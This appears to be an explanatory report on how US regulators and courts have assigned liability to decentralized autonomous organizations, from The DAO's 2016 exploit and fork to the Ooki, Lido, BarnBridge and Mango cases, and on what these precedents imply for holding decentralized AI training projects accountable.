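# What enforcement against decentralized autonomous organizations implies for decentralized AI development

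## DAOs, decentralized AI and how the law finds a defendant

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes decisions by token votes and carries them out through programs on a blockchain. DAOs have run exchanges and investment services, taken in other people's money and sometimes lost it. US agencies and courts have therefore had to decide who is legally responsible when a group with no company behind it and no chief does harm. Their decisions also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because startups and volunteers now train AI models on computers that belong to many different people, and some of them hope to create a system that no single party controls.

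### The parts of a DAO

Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, want to offer loans without running a bank. They begin with a blockchain, a digital ledger on which people record and carry out transactions without a central authority. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an early ruling on a DAO that pools its users' cryptocurrency, Judge Chhabria (2024) describes how Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, works. It stores information in blocks, each linked to the ones before and after it. Validators run programs that confirm each new block. They earn Ether, Ethereum's currency, for this work, and they put up Ether of their own, which they can lose if they confirm transactions wrongly or dishonestly.

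Ana and Ben put a smart contract on that ledger, which is a program that runs as written when someone calls it. Their program lends $100 worth of one currency to anyone who deposits $150 worth of another, and it sells the deposit if its value drops below $120. No person reviews the loan. Despite the name, a smart contract is only code and need not be a legal agreement.

Next they create 1,000 governance tokens, tradable units that give their holders votes on how the project runs. Ana and Ben keep 200 each, sell 350 to an investment fund and give the other 250 to early users. When someone proposes doubling the loan fee from 0.5 to 1 percent, the holders argue about it on a web forum and then vote on the blockchain, one vote per token. Ana and the fund vote yes with their 550 tokens, so the fee goes up even if everybody else votes no. A token vote is therefore closer to a shareholders' meeting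 than to a town election, and two or three members may decide for a group of hundreds. The plaintiff in the Lido case alleged a similar concentration, with the founders and early institutional investors holding most of the tokens.

The fees flow into a treasury, an account on the blockchain that the group spends by vote. Say it holds $40,000.

Ana and Ben also hold administrator keys, credentials that let their holder change, pause or redirect a deployed program. Such keys were central to *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In that case, a company held keys that let it update a trading platform's code, suspend trading and direct funds to users. In 2021 its founders transferred the keys to a DAO, whose token holders then voted on how to use them. Ana and Ben likewise transfer their keys to a DAO.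 They could instead have destroyed the keys, after which nobody could have altered the program.

Now a thief finds a flaw in the program and takes $500,000 of the users' deposits. While investigating the theft, the state regulator discovers that the service never had a lending license. The users want their money back, and the regulator wants the lending to stop.

### What the law uses in place of a company

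Had Ana and Ben formed a company, the next steps would be dull. A company is a legal body separate from its owners. It has a name to sue, an address on file and an agent who accepts court papers. Its owners normally lose no more than they put in, which lawyers call limited liability. The users would sue the company and collect what they could from the $40,000 and anything else it owned, and the investment fund would write off its stake. (Limited liability does not cover a person's own wrongdoing, so Ana would still be in trouble if she had planted the flaw.)

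When a group has not formed a company, courts use two older categories, and the group can belong to either without signing anything. One is the unincorporated association, which under California's statute requires two or more persons, mutual consent and a common lawful purpose, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in the Ooki case. The state's courts also look for a common name and for circumstances in which fairness requires treating the group as a legal entity. The federal definition is nearly the same but does not require the purpose to be lawful.

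A general partnership is narrower in one respect, since it requires a business run for profit. Under California law, two or more persons who carry on such a business as co-owners are partners "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Chhabria adds that the partners' agreement can be oral or implied, and that an arrangement to share profits is evidence of a partnership but not required for one. This is dangerous for members because partners are jointly and severally liable, which means a creditor can collect the whole of a debt from any one of them. If a court found Ana, Ben and the fund to be partners, the users could collect the full $500,000 from the fund, which has the money, and the fund would have to recover Ana's and Ben's shares from them.

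Partners can avoid personal liability by choosing another form, such as a limited liability partnership. A DAO can do so with a legal wrapper, a registered or statutory form that bears the group's liabilities in its members' place. Matsumura and Hopkins, lawyers who advise such groups, recommend wrappers in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, partly for that protection and partly because a wrapped DAO can sign contracts and make grants like any other organization. The risk looks worst for latecomers. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that someone who becomes a general partner by buying tokens on the open market could face potentially unlimited liability for things that went wrong earlier.

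### Four questions for a project without a leader

How much any of this helps the users and the regulator depends on whom they can sue, how they can notify that defendant, which participants must pay, and whether a court order would stop the conduct.

Federal courts look to the law of the state where they sit to decide whether a group can be sued, but plaintiffs enforcing federal rights can sue a partnership or association in its common name even if state law would not allow it. Ana and Ben's lending program is just code, but its users are suing the people who vote on what the code does. The judges in the Ooki and Lido cases gave similar answers to the usual objection that a DAO is software and therefore cannot be sued.

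The defendant must also have proper notice of the case. For a partnership or association, the federal rules call for delivering the papers to an officer or agent, or using a method that state law provides. Ana and Ben's group has no officers and no office. In such cases, California law lets a judge approve any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice", which for an online group can mean a post on its own forum.

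Working out who must pay is harder. Votes come from blockchain addresses, which don't identify their owners, so somebody has to connect tokens to people. Even then, it is unclear whether a user who received one free token and never voted is liable for $500,000. The law firm Kramer Levin notes that under California law an association's members may be liable for a judgment that the association does not pay. The treasury is the obvious place to look first, but the people who hold its keys have to release the money. In the Ooki case, the firm thought they were probably outside the United States and unlikely to give up the funds voluntarily.

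Even with a court order, a regulator may be unable to stop the program. Token holders can obey an order to pause it as long as they control the administrator keys. If Ana and Ben had destroyed the keys, nobody who received the order could comply. A court can still have websites taken down, which will keep out most ordinary users. But Kramer Levin points out that technically proficient people can use general-purpose software to reach a smart contract directly, and that blocking access at the blockchain level would likely take a coordinated international effort.

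An accountability gap exists when nobody can find a person to answer for a system. An incapacitation gap exists when someone is responsible, but acting against them does not change the running system. For example, Ana and Ben could be bankrupt and under injunction while the program kept issuing loans.

### How much each legal document proves

The legal record on DAOs includes several kinds of document, of which agency reports carry the least weight. Section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US investment markets, publish information about violations it discovers. According to *Karmel's Dissent* (2022), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a small number of SEC investigations end with such a report instead of a complaint or an administrative order. The report typically gives the facts as the agency found them and explains how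 the conduct broke the law. It is a good guide to what the agency will do next, but no judge has tested its reasoning, and it doesn't order anyone to pay or stop.

A settlement goes further, because the people who sign it take on obligations. But it binds only them, and people settle for many reasons, including the cost of fighting. A settlement can include an agency's legal theory without anyone having argued against it. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated a settlement signed by the platform's founders as a sign that the facts were unlikely to be disputed, but not as authority on what a DAO is in law.

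That 2023 decision was a default judgment, a judgment against a defendant who never appeared. Such a judgment has full force, so the court can impose penalties and forbid conduct. The judge must still check that the court has power over the defendant and consider whether the complaint describes a violation of the law. But the court takes the complaint's well-pleaded allegations about liability as true and need not make detailed findings of its own. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, included "Findings of Fact" in the order it proposed to the Ooki judge, who declined to adopt them as findings.

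A ruling on a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early, also takes the plaintiff's alleged facts as true. A plaintiff who survives the motion wins only the right to continue. Chhabria made this clear in the Lido ruling, writing that whether a partnership exists is a question of fact and that evidence might later show that the partnership included only the founders, or everyone who held a token. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* gave the same warning about an earlier case over the platform that became Ooki.

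Which of these two counts for more depends on the use. A default judgment binds the defendant now, and the denial of a motion to dismiss does not order anyone to pay. As evidence of how judges will read the law, however, the ruling on the motion is usually better, because the defendants' lawyers have turned up and tried to knock the theory down. (The Ooki case is a partial exception, since four outside groups argued the DAO's side of the law without representing it.)

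A judgment after trial is stronger evidence of the facts than any of these, because both sides have presented evidence and cross-examined each other's witnesses, and a judge or jury has decided what happened. But one federal district judge's view of the law does not bind another; only an appeals court's ruling can do that. Neither the 2023 Ooki judgment nor the 2024 Lido ruling followed a trial, so both show much more about how the law would apply to certain facts than about whether those facts were true.

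### Open weights, distributed training and decentralized training

An AI model's behavior depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term refers only to the release of the finished model, so a single company may have done all the training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading out the training. In distributed training, one organization controls the work across several computing sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute the hardware, often over ordinary Internet connections. Newer methods make this practical by letting the machines share results far less often. In one of the paper's worked examples, a training step takes 4 seconds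 and sharing the results takes 60 seconds, so machines that share after every step spend about 6 percent of their time training. If they share every 500 steps, the figure rises above 97 percent.

Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as having no central coordinating entity, but they also report that, as of 2025, no training protocol had become fully decentralized. Their example, a model named INTELLECT-1, qualifies because it had many contributors in many places. It is therefore safer to use "decentralized" to describe who supplies the hardware, and to ask separately whether there is a coordinator who chooses the data, code, participants and release. A coordinator can be sued, much as Ana and Ben can. Once the model's weights are public, however, stopping it is harder because the coordinator cannot recall the copies. Kryś and colleagues think regulators would still have some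 control over an open-weight model, because running one at scale takes specialized chips that are mostly in large data centers. They worry more about a true peer-to-peer network, in which the participants' machines coordinate directly with one another and admit newcomers without anyone's approval. Such a network might both train and run a model, with no obvious party to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene.

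## An agency report and settlements: the 2016 DAO exploit and the SEC's position

The first DAO to attract a large amount of money was an investment fund called The DAO. It raised about 12 million ether in the spring of 2016, and less than three weeks after the sale closed, an attacker took almost a third of it. Ethereum's community was supposed to have no leaders, but when it had to make a decision to get the money back, some people had far more say than others. A year later, the SEC published its view that The DAO had sold securities, and it followed that view in its dealings with DAOs until 2025.

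### A fund without managers

The idea came from Slock.it, a German startup. Buyers would send ether to The DAO's smart contract and receive tokens. Anyone could then propose a project, the token holders would vote on whether to fund it, and they would share any profits. A program would count the votes and release the money.

People still had to check who was behind each proposal, and Slock.it chose a group of curators, most of them well known in the Ethereum project, to do it. The program would pay only addresses that the curators had put on an approved list.

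The sale ran from April 30 to May 28, 2016. According to DuPont (2017), several anonymous people associated with DAOhub, the project's online hub, put the code on the blockchain, and an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people invested. They paid about 14 percent of all the ether in existence for about 1.15 billion tokens. The SEC valued that ether at about $150 million and DuPont at about $250 million. Ether's price was rising quickly, so the difference may come from the date each chose.

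An investor who disliked the fund's direction could leave by "splitting", which meant moving a share of the ether into a new, smaller copy of the fund known as a child DAO. Splitting was supposed to protect minority investors, but in May 2016, before any theft, *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium* warned that people who split were open to attack. It also found that voting was biased toward approval. Casting a vote locked up the voter's tokens until the vote ended, so investors who thought a proposal was bad had a reason not to vote, while its supporters voted yes. The paper urged the curators to stop approving proposals until these problems were fixed.

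### How the attacker emptied the fund

The flaw an attacker used was in the order of the program's steps. For example, a contract might hold 1,000 units of currency, 100 deposited by the attacker and 900 by other people. When someone asks to withdraw, the contract looks up that person's balance, sends the money, and then sets the balance to zero.

On Ethereum, the account that receives a payment can itself be a program, which runs when the payment arrives. The attacker therefore withdraws to a program that responds to any payment by requesting another withdrawal. The contract looks up the attacker's balance, finds 100 and sends 100, which leaves 900 in the pool. The second request arrives before the contract can set the balance to zero, so the contract still finds 100 and sends another 100. After ten payments the pool is empty. The contract then finishes the ten withdrawals it had started,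 setting the balance to zero each time. The attacker now has 1,000 units, 900 of which belonged to other people.

The fix is to set the balance to zero before paying, so that the second request would have nothing to withdraw. Programmers had written this fix into a planned new version of The DAO a few days before the attack. But nobody could edit the version that held the money, and moving the ether to a new contract would have required a token vote after at least two weeks of debate. Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) reports that Stephan Tual, chief operating officer of The DAO's promoter, Slock.it, had said only days before the attack that this kind of bug put no DAO funds at risk.

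On June 17 the attacker used the split function in this way, making it call itself many times in a single transaction. The attacker also moved the tokens to another account before the program zeroed the balance, and so could use them again.

An anonymous letter that claimed to come from the attacker put the takings at 3,641,694 ether. Fortune (2016) quoted its argument that the code offered extra ether to people who split, and that the writer had "rightfully claimed" this reward. If a program's code is the whole agreement between its users, it is hard to say what was wrong with that. Hardly anyone who had lost money accepted it. (Some early accounts, such as Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, gave the loss as $150 million, which was roughly the value of the whole fund. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin* put the stolen ether at around $40 million.)

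### The rescue

The stolen ether was in a child DAO, which, like any new child DAO, could not pay anything out for its first few weeks. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) that the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days. He suggested using that time for a "soft fork", a change under which the miners, who then ran the computers that added new blocks, would refuse any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its children. This would freeze the money without reversing any transactions.

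*DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how Ethereum's developers would then find out whether miners supported the freeze. Every Ethereum block has a limit on the amount of computing it can contain, which miners can raise or lower slightly. A new version of Geth, the most common Ethereum software, let miners who favored the freeze lower the limit. If it stood at or below 4 million units when the chain reached block 1,800,000, about six days later, all the updated software would begin blocking the withdrawals. Miners who did not update counted as opposed.

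By several accounts the freeze had wide support. Then Emin Gün Sirer, a Cornell professor, and two students, Tjaden Hess and River Keefer, found that it would leave the whole network open to attack. Under the freeze, miners would have to run a transaction to learn whether it took money out of The DAO, and if it did, they would discard it and collect no fee. Anyone could therefore swamp miners with long calculations for free. Lange (2016) told users of the problem in *Security Alert* on June 28 and said they could avoid the harm by voting the freeze down. IBTimes UK reported that Buterin saw some good in this because it meant that a small group of miners could not censor transactions on its own.

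Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers who called themselves Robin Hood tried to take the money back using much the same method as the thief, and partly succeeded.

That left a "hard fork", a change that everyone running Ethereum would have to adopt to stay on the same ledger. Wilcke (2016) set out the plan in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog. At block 1,920,000 the software would move all the ether held by The DAO and its child DAOs into a new refund contract, from which investors could withdraw 1 ether for every 100 tokens. The developers would choose Geth's default setting by holding a poll on Carbonvote, a site where each ether counted as one vote. More than 85 percent of the votes were in favor, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022), though only a small fraction of all ether was used to vote.

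The change took effect on July 20. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 percent of miners were working on the new version. Investors had already withdrawn about 4.5 million ether. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), a later technical record, calls the fork an "irregular state change" in which the software moved balances at one block without their holders' permission, leaving the old transactions and Ethereum's rules unchanged. In September 2016, Fortune (2016) had described the fork as a full rollback that rewrote the ledger, which is not quite right.

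Some people rejected the fork and continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether. In *The Ethereum Classic Declaration Of Independence* they promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains.

### Who decided

Everyone involved denied being in charge. Wilcke wrote that no single entity, including the foundation, could make the decision. A week after the fork, Buterin wrote in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that the foundation was supporting the community's consensus.

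But the developers had more influence than these statements suggest. They wrote the code for each option and chose the poll, the deadline and what the result would change. The poll set only Geth's default, but a user who simply installed the next update would end up on whichever chain the developers' software selected. After the fork, the foundation put its resources behind the chain that kept the name Ethereum. Fortune reported that developers had also lobbied openly for the change, and Buterin was one of The DAO's curators. The pressure was sometimes blunt, as in a message from Slock.it's account, reproduced in Todd's *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, that asked for the identity of anyone organizing opposition to a fork.

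Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues (2018), in *Now the Code Runs Itself*, use legal philosophy to explain why this power was easy to overlook. Hans Kelsen thought a rule was valid if it came from the right procedure, whoever was in office. A blockchain is similar, since miners accept a transaction if it fits the protocol, whether or not it is fair. Kelsen's opponent Carl Schmitt replied that rules work only in normal times, and that the true sovereign is whoever decides that an emergency has arisen and what to do about it. (Reijers and colleagues reject Schmitt's politics, which led to Nazism, but think the criticism is worth answering.) The attack on The DAO was such an emergency, because the code had no procedure for it and people had to decide outside the code.

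Legal scholars disagree about whether blockchain developers should be treated as fiduciaries, people such as trustees whom the law requires to put others' interests first. Walch (2019), in *In Code(rs) We Trust*, argues that decentralized governance of public blockchains is a myth and that some of the people who create and run them act much like fiduciaries. *Blockchain Developers and Fiduciary Duty* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) disputes this, arguing from a study of the two most prominent public blockchains that core developers' role in governance does not justify such duties.

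Ethereum's developers could not have carried out the fork alone, as the minority chain shows. If a judge had ordered the foundation to return the money in July 2016, it could have published the software and then hoped that miners would run it. But the miners needed the developers to write that software. The people who write the shared software and choose its default settings are an obvious place to look for leaders in any supposedly leaderless project, including one that trains an AI model on volunteers' computers.

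The fork also prevented an incapacitation gap, because a large enough majority could change the blockchain even though nobody could change The DAO's program. The fork took a month of emergency work for a fund that held a seventh of the blockchain's currency, and few victims of a smaller theft could expect the same response.

### The SEC's 2017 report

On July 25, 2017, the SEC published a report of its investigation under Section 21(a), in which it classified The DAO's tokens as "investment contracts", a broad category of securities. Anyone who sells a security, such as a stock or bond, in the United States must register the sale with the agency or qualify for an exemption. Registration is meant to ensure that buyers receive certain information.

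The Supreme Court defined an investment contract in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold small strips of a Florida orange grove, and an affiliated company offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit. Most buyers lived elsewhere and did not know how to grow oranges. The Court held that they had bought securities because they had invested money in a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts.

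The SEC had little trouble with most of this test. Ether counted as an investment of money because the law does not require cash. The agency discussed the common enterprise only briefly, since the investors had pooled their ether in one fund that would pay for projects on behalf of them all. Investors could expect profits because the promotional materials described a for-profit venture that would fund projects in return for a share of the proceeds.

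The difficult question was whether the profits would come from the efforts of others, because The DAO's supporters could say that the token holders ran the fund themselves by voting. The SEC considered whether someone other than the investors did the essential managerial work, on which the venture's success or failure depended, and concluded that Slock.it, its founders and the curators did.

Slock.it's founders created The DAO and promoted it as experts. They ran its online forums, answered investors' questions, chose the curators and planned to submit the first major proposal. They also stepped in when The DAO was attacked. The curators had more formal powers. They decided whether and in what order proposals went to a vote, and they could halve the quorum every other week. Token holders could propose replacing a curator, but the curators had to approve that proposal before anyone could vote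 on it.

The SEC then found that voting gave holders little control, for two reasons. Holders could vote only on proposals that the curators had approved, often without enough information to judge them, so the agency thought the vote was largely perfunctory. The holders were also numerous, scattered and pseudonymous, which made it hard to form a bloc large enough to exercise control. The agency pointed out that they had been unable to respond to the attack without help from Slock.it and others. It compared their rights to those of corporate shareholders, whose shares are securities even though they carry votes.

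This argument is strong on the curators, whose powers anyone could read in the code. It is weaker on how holders would have behaved, because the attack came before The DAO had funded any projects, and nobody knows whether they would have become more active with practice. The argument would be much harder to apply to a DAO with no curators and a few large holders who vote on everything.

The report also addressed the objection that there was no company to regulate. Securities law requires issuers to register, and the statute defines an issuer as any "person", including an unincorporated organization. The DAO was therefore an issuer in the SEC's view, although it had never filed any papers. Platforms that let people trade such tokens had to register as exchanges or qualify for an exemption.

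The SEC (2017) announced that it had decided not to bring charges "or make findings of violations in the Report". It wanted to warn the industry. By then the fork had let investors withdraw their ether, which left less for a lawsuit to recover, although the agency did not give that as its reason. Without charges, the report left open who would have had to pay. It also did not discuss how anyone could serve papers on The DAO, or whether an ordinary token holder might be liable for an unregistered sale.

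The report decided nothing, but it could still help people considering lawsuits. Mitchell (2017), in *DAO Report of Investigation*, thought the report had laid out a case against The DAO, its organizers, the curators and the trading platforms, and predicted that private investors would find it "very handy". Critics object to this kind of influence. The article on Section 21(a) reports at CLS Blue Sky Blog cites a complaint by Roberta Karmel, an SEC commissioner in the late 1970s, about "regulation by prosecution", in which the agency expands its authority through enforcement instead of asking Congress for a law or writing a rule and inviting comments. According to the article, some of this criticism applies to the DAO report, which made a close call under a notoriously vague test.

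### Settlements with BarnBridge and Mango

The SEC later collected money directly from DAOs. In December 2023 it settled charges against BarnBridge DAO and its two founders, Tyler Ward and Troy Murray. BarnBridge pooled investors' cryptocurrency, lent it out for interest, and sold claims on the returns, called SMART Yield bonds. Investors could buy a "senior" claim with a steadier return or a "junior" claim that took on more of the risk. The pools attracted more than $509 million. The SEC compared the bonds to conventional asset-backed securities, and charged BarnBridge with selling them without registration and running an unregistered investment company.

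BarnBridge agreed to give up nearly $1.5 million in proceeds, and Ward and Murray agreed to pay $125,000 each. None of them admitted or denied the SEC's findings. A DAO cannot sign a settlement by itself, so BarnBridge's token holders had voted in October to comply with the agency's order.

In September 2024 the SEC settled with Mango DAO, whose members governed a cryptocurrency trading platform called Mango Markets. It also charged two ordinary legal entities, the Blockworks Foundation and Mango Labs. The DAO and the foundation had raised more than $70 million since August 2021 by selling governance tokens called MNGO, which the agency considered unregistered securities. The SEC also accused the foundation and Mango Labs of acting as unregistered brokers.

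Together the three agreed to pay nearly $700,000. They also had to destroy their own MNGO tokens, ask trading platforms to stop listing MNGO, and refrain from asking any platform to list it again. Mango's token holders had voted in August to offer a settlement in which the DAO would pay about $223,000 of the penalty. The platform began winding down early in 2025.

BarnBridge's bonds were investment products run on a blockchain, and a bank selling something similar would also have had to register. The Mango case, by contrast, covered governance tokens. If those are securities, then so are the tokens of many other DAOs, and selling voting rights in a DAO becomes a regulated activity.

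These settlements resolved some practical questions that the 2017 report left open. A DAO can be charged in its own name, its members can approve a settlement by vote, and its treasury can pay. But both groups cooperated, and both had founders or companies that the SEC could identify and charge at the same time, so the cases don't show what would happen to a DAO whose members ignored the agency. Because both cases settled, no judge decided whether MNGO was a security.

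### The SEC and Congress since 2025

The SEC changed direction after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Acting Chairman Mark Uyeda set up a crypto task force under Commissioner Hester Peirce, who had long criticized the agency's cryptocurrency cases. By the end of February the SEC had dropped its lawsuit against the exchange Coinbase and closed its investigation of Uniswap Labs, which developed a trading protocol that token holders govern as a DAO.

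Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April, said in June that engineers should not fall under securities law just for publishing code. In a November speech he proposed sorting tokens by type. A token that gets its value from a functional, decentralized system would not be a security, but a stock in token form would be. He also distinguished a token from the deal under which it is sold. In his view, a founder who sells tokens and promises to build a network has offered an investment contract, but once the founder has kept those promises or clearly failed to, people who trade the tokens are no longer trading that contract. In March 2026 the Commission issued a formal interpretation along the same lines.

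The *Howey* test still applies, since the SEC cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The DAO's tokens would probably be securities under the new approach too, because they were shares in the profits of an investment fund, and BarnBridge's bonds probably would be as well. The change matters most for governance tokens like MNGO, and a DAO that sold such tokens today would have much less reason to expect the SEC to pursue it. A later Commission could change the approach again, though, and private plaintiffs can still sue under the securities laws.

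Congress has tried to settle the matter by statute, and the House passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act) in July 2025. According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, the bill's main mechanism is certifying a blockchain as "mature", which moves oversight of its token from the SEC to the CFTC. The bill also exempts some decentralized finance from certain rules. Under the House text, a blockchain is not mature if one person, or a group under common control, controls it. The text also treats a "decentralized governance system" and its participants as separate persons, unless they are under common control or have agreed to act together.

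The Senate's version focused more on projects that only look decentralized. CryptoDesk's *The CLARITY Act Just Wrote Down What 'Decentralized' Means in US Law* (2026) reports that the revised 630-page draft created a category of "non-decentralized finance trading protocols" and told the SEC, the CFTC and the Treasury to write rules for whoever controls them. Under such a law, a project's own label would matter little, and regulators would look for the people with power over the program, much as the SEC had looked past The DAO's voters to its curators.

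The CLARITY Act has not become law. On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking it up, short of the 60 votes it needed to proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of its main sponsors, has blamed Democrats and says the draft included more than 100 changes they had asked for. In mid-November, Daodu (2026) was still asking whether it could pass before January in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*. If it doesn't, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and start over.

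### Too weak to control, but still a partner

The SEC's argument that token holders' votes gave them no real control over The DAO does not necessarily protect them from liability as partners. Under *Howey* it matters who does the work that produces the profit, but co-owners of a business can be partners without being equally active. A co-owner can leave the running of a restaurant entirely to a friend and still owe its suppliers.

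In the lending program from the previous section, Ana, Ben and an investment fund held 750 of the 1,000 tokens. If an early user named Carla has 10, her votes almost never change anything and her hopes of profit rest on Ana's and Ben's work, so she has a good argument that she bought a security. If she also shares in the fees and votes on how the business runs, the users who lost $500,000 can argue, perhaps correctly, that she is a partner, even though she lost every vote she cast.

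Courts have seen this overlap in securities cases before. In *Williamson v. Tucker* (1981), a federal appeals court said that a share in a general partnership is usually not a security, because partners have the power to protect themselves. It made exceptions for partners who have no more power than a limited partner would, who know too little about business to use their power, or who depend on a manager they cannot realistically replace. Such people can be investors in substance even though they are formally partners. Under *Williamson*, they get investors' rights, such as proper disclosures, but are not released from the partnership's debts.

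A DAO's lawyers therefore have a difficult choice in how to describe its token holders. Stressing that the holders are active and powerful weakens the claim that the tokens are securities, but it also supplies evidence that the holders are partners. If the lawyers instead stress that the holders are passive, they support the claim that the founders sold unregistered securities. Even showing that the holders are passive may not protect them from liability, because judges in private suits have allowed claims to go ahead on the theory that token holders were general partners.

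The SEC's change of policy since 2025 does little for Carla because partnership liability comes mostly from state law, which the agency does not control. The House's rule that a governance system and its participants are separate persons defines terms for the federal securities and commodities laws, so it does not determine who owes the money when a DAO's users sue under state law.

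## A default judgment: the CFTC's case against Ooki DAO

BarnBridge and Mango settled with the SEC because their token holders voted to. When the CFTC charged Ooki DAO, a group that ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, its members discussed the case online and held a poll about it, but nobody defended it in court. In June 2023 a federal judge entered a default judgment, based almost entirely on facts from the CFTC, that ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and take down its website.

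### A trading company becomes a DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded and ran bZeroX, the Delaware company that started the platform. From June 2019 the company operated the bZx Protocol, a set of Ethereum smart contracts for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, which records the agency's settlement with the company and its founders, gives the example of a trader who expects ether to rise against DAI, a currency pegged to the dollar. The trader sends collateral to a contract. The contract borrows DAI from a pool supplied by other users, exchanges it for ether on a separate trading platform, locks up the ether and gives the trader a token that represents the bet.

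Suppose the trader puts up $1,000 and bets five times that amount. If ether rises or falls 10 percent, the trader gains or loses about $500. A fall of 20 percent would use up the whole $1,000, so the program sells the position before then to protect the people who lent the DAI.

The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, generally lets businesses offer such bets to ordinary customers only through a registered exchange. A firm that takes the orders and collateral must also register as a "futures commission merchant" and verify its customers' identities. bZeroX never registered, and it advertised the lack of identity checks as an advantage on its website.

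Only Bean and Kistner held the administrator keys, which controlled the code and the users' funds. They used the keys several times to pause trading and block withdrawals after reported thefts. The platform earned about $500,000 in fees between June 2020 and August 2021.

On August 23, 2021, the company handed the protocol and its keys to a DAO. Kistner had told users on a public call that this would make the project "future-proof" and that when regulators asked it to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

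Very little else changed. The next day Bean and Kistner proposed a budget for marketing, software and legal costs, and the token holders approved it in September. Proposals usually started on a forum, then went to a nonbinding "snapshot vote". If a proposal had enough support, holders cast binding votes on the blockchain, and people the DAO had authorized carried out the result. In December the holders voted to pay members who had lost money in a theft, and to rename the group Ooki DAO.

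### Two actions on one day

On September 22, 2022, the CFTC (2022) announced a settlement with bZeroX and its two founders, Bean and Kistner, and a lawsuit against Ooki DAO. The company and the founders agreed to pay $250,000, each liable for the full amount. Bean and Kistner also had to help the CFTC with its lawsuit and leave the DAO, so they could no longer make proposals or vote.

The agency held the founders personally liable on two grounds. For the period before the handover, it used a Commodity Exchange Act rule that makes people who control a company liable when it breaks the law. For the period after, it treated them as members of a for-profit unincorporated association, and state courts have held that members of such a group owe its debts as partners do. To show that Ooki DAO existed for profit, the CFTC pointed to its fees, revenue and the money it had distributed to members.

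The CFTC then reasoned that a token holder became a member of the group by voting tokens to affect the outcome of a governance vote. The law firm Skadden (2022) called this a novel way of holding individual members responsible for regulatory violations. The complaint against the DAO defined the group in the same way, and asked the court to restrain "the Ooki DAO and its members" and to order penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits.

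### Could the CFTC sue the DAO at all?

Four outside groups filed briefs as amici curiae, or friends of the court: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Paradigm, the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, and LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and programmers. All four argued that the CFTC had not named a proper defendant.

Paradigm and the DeFi Education Fund argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like trying to hold the Internet liable. Judge William Orrick rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys to govern the protocol, so when the keys passed to the token holders, the CFTC could sue them as a group for the same conduct. He limited the point to "this specific case". The CFTC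 had drawn a similar line in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), which described the protocol as software and the DAO as the organization of voters that controlled the software.

A harder objection was that the voters were not really a group. The DeFi Education Fund (2022) pointed out that an association needs people who have joined by mutual consent for a common objective. People do not form an association by answering the same Twitter poll or voting on proposals at Change.org. A token holder might never speak to another holder, and one who voted only on the DAO's new name had not really agreed to run an illegal exchange.

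Orrick replied that the legal test is whether people consented to join a group, and that they can do so without agreeing about its decisions. A holder who did not want the power to vote could sell the token or give it away. The common purpose was governing the DAO, especially deciding how to spend its treasury.

This is a good answer if the votes controlled the money and the code, because people who answer a Twitter poll control neither. But the DeFi Education Fund also claimed that the founders or others could act on the votes or ignore them. If so, Ooki's votes were closer to a poll than Orrick thought. A trial could have shown who held the keys from day to day and whether that person could refuse to carry out a vote. When the amici disputed the DAO's control again in 2023, Orrick answered that he had already decided the question in December 2022. But he had relied on the CFTC's complaint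 then, so nobody ever tested whether the votes controlled the money and the code, which was the most important fact in the case.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more technical argument. California's definition of an unincorporated association requires a lawful purpose, and the state's courts have refused to treat street gangs as associations for that reason. If the founders created the DAO to escape the law, as the CFTC alleged, its purpose might be unlawful too. Orrick rejected the comparison with gangs because running a trading platform is legal if the operator follows the rules, and the DAO had done plainly lawful things, such as compensating the victims of a theft. He also had to decide whether fairness required treating the group as a legal entity, and wrote that it did because the platform was allegedly operating in violation of federal law and "someone must be responsible".

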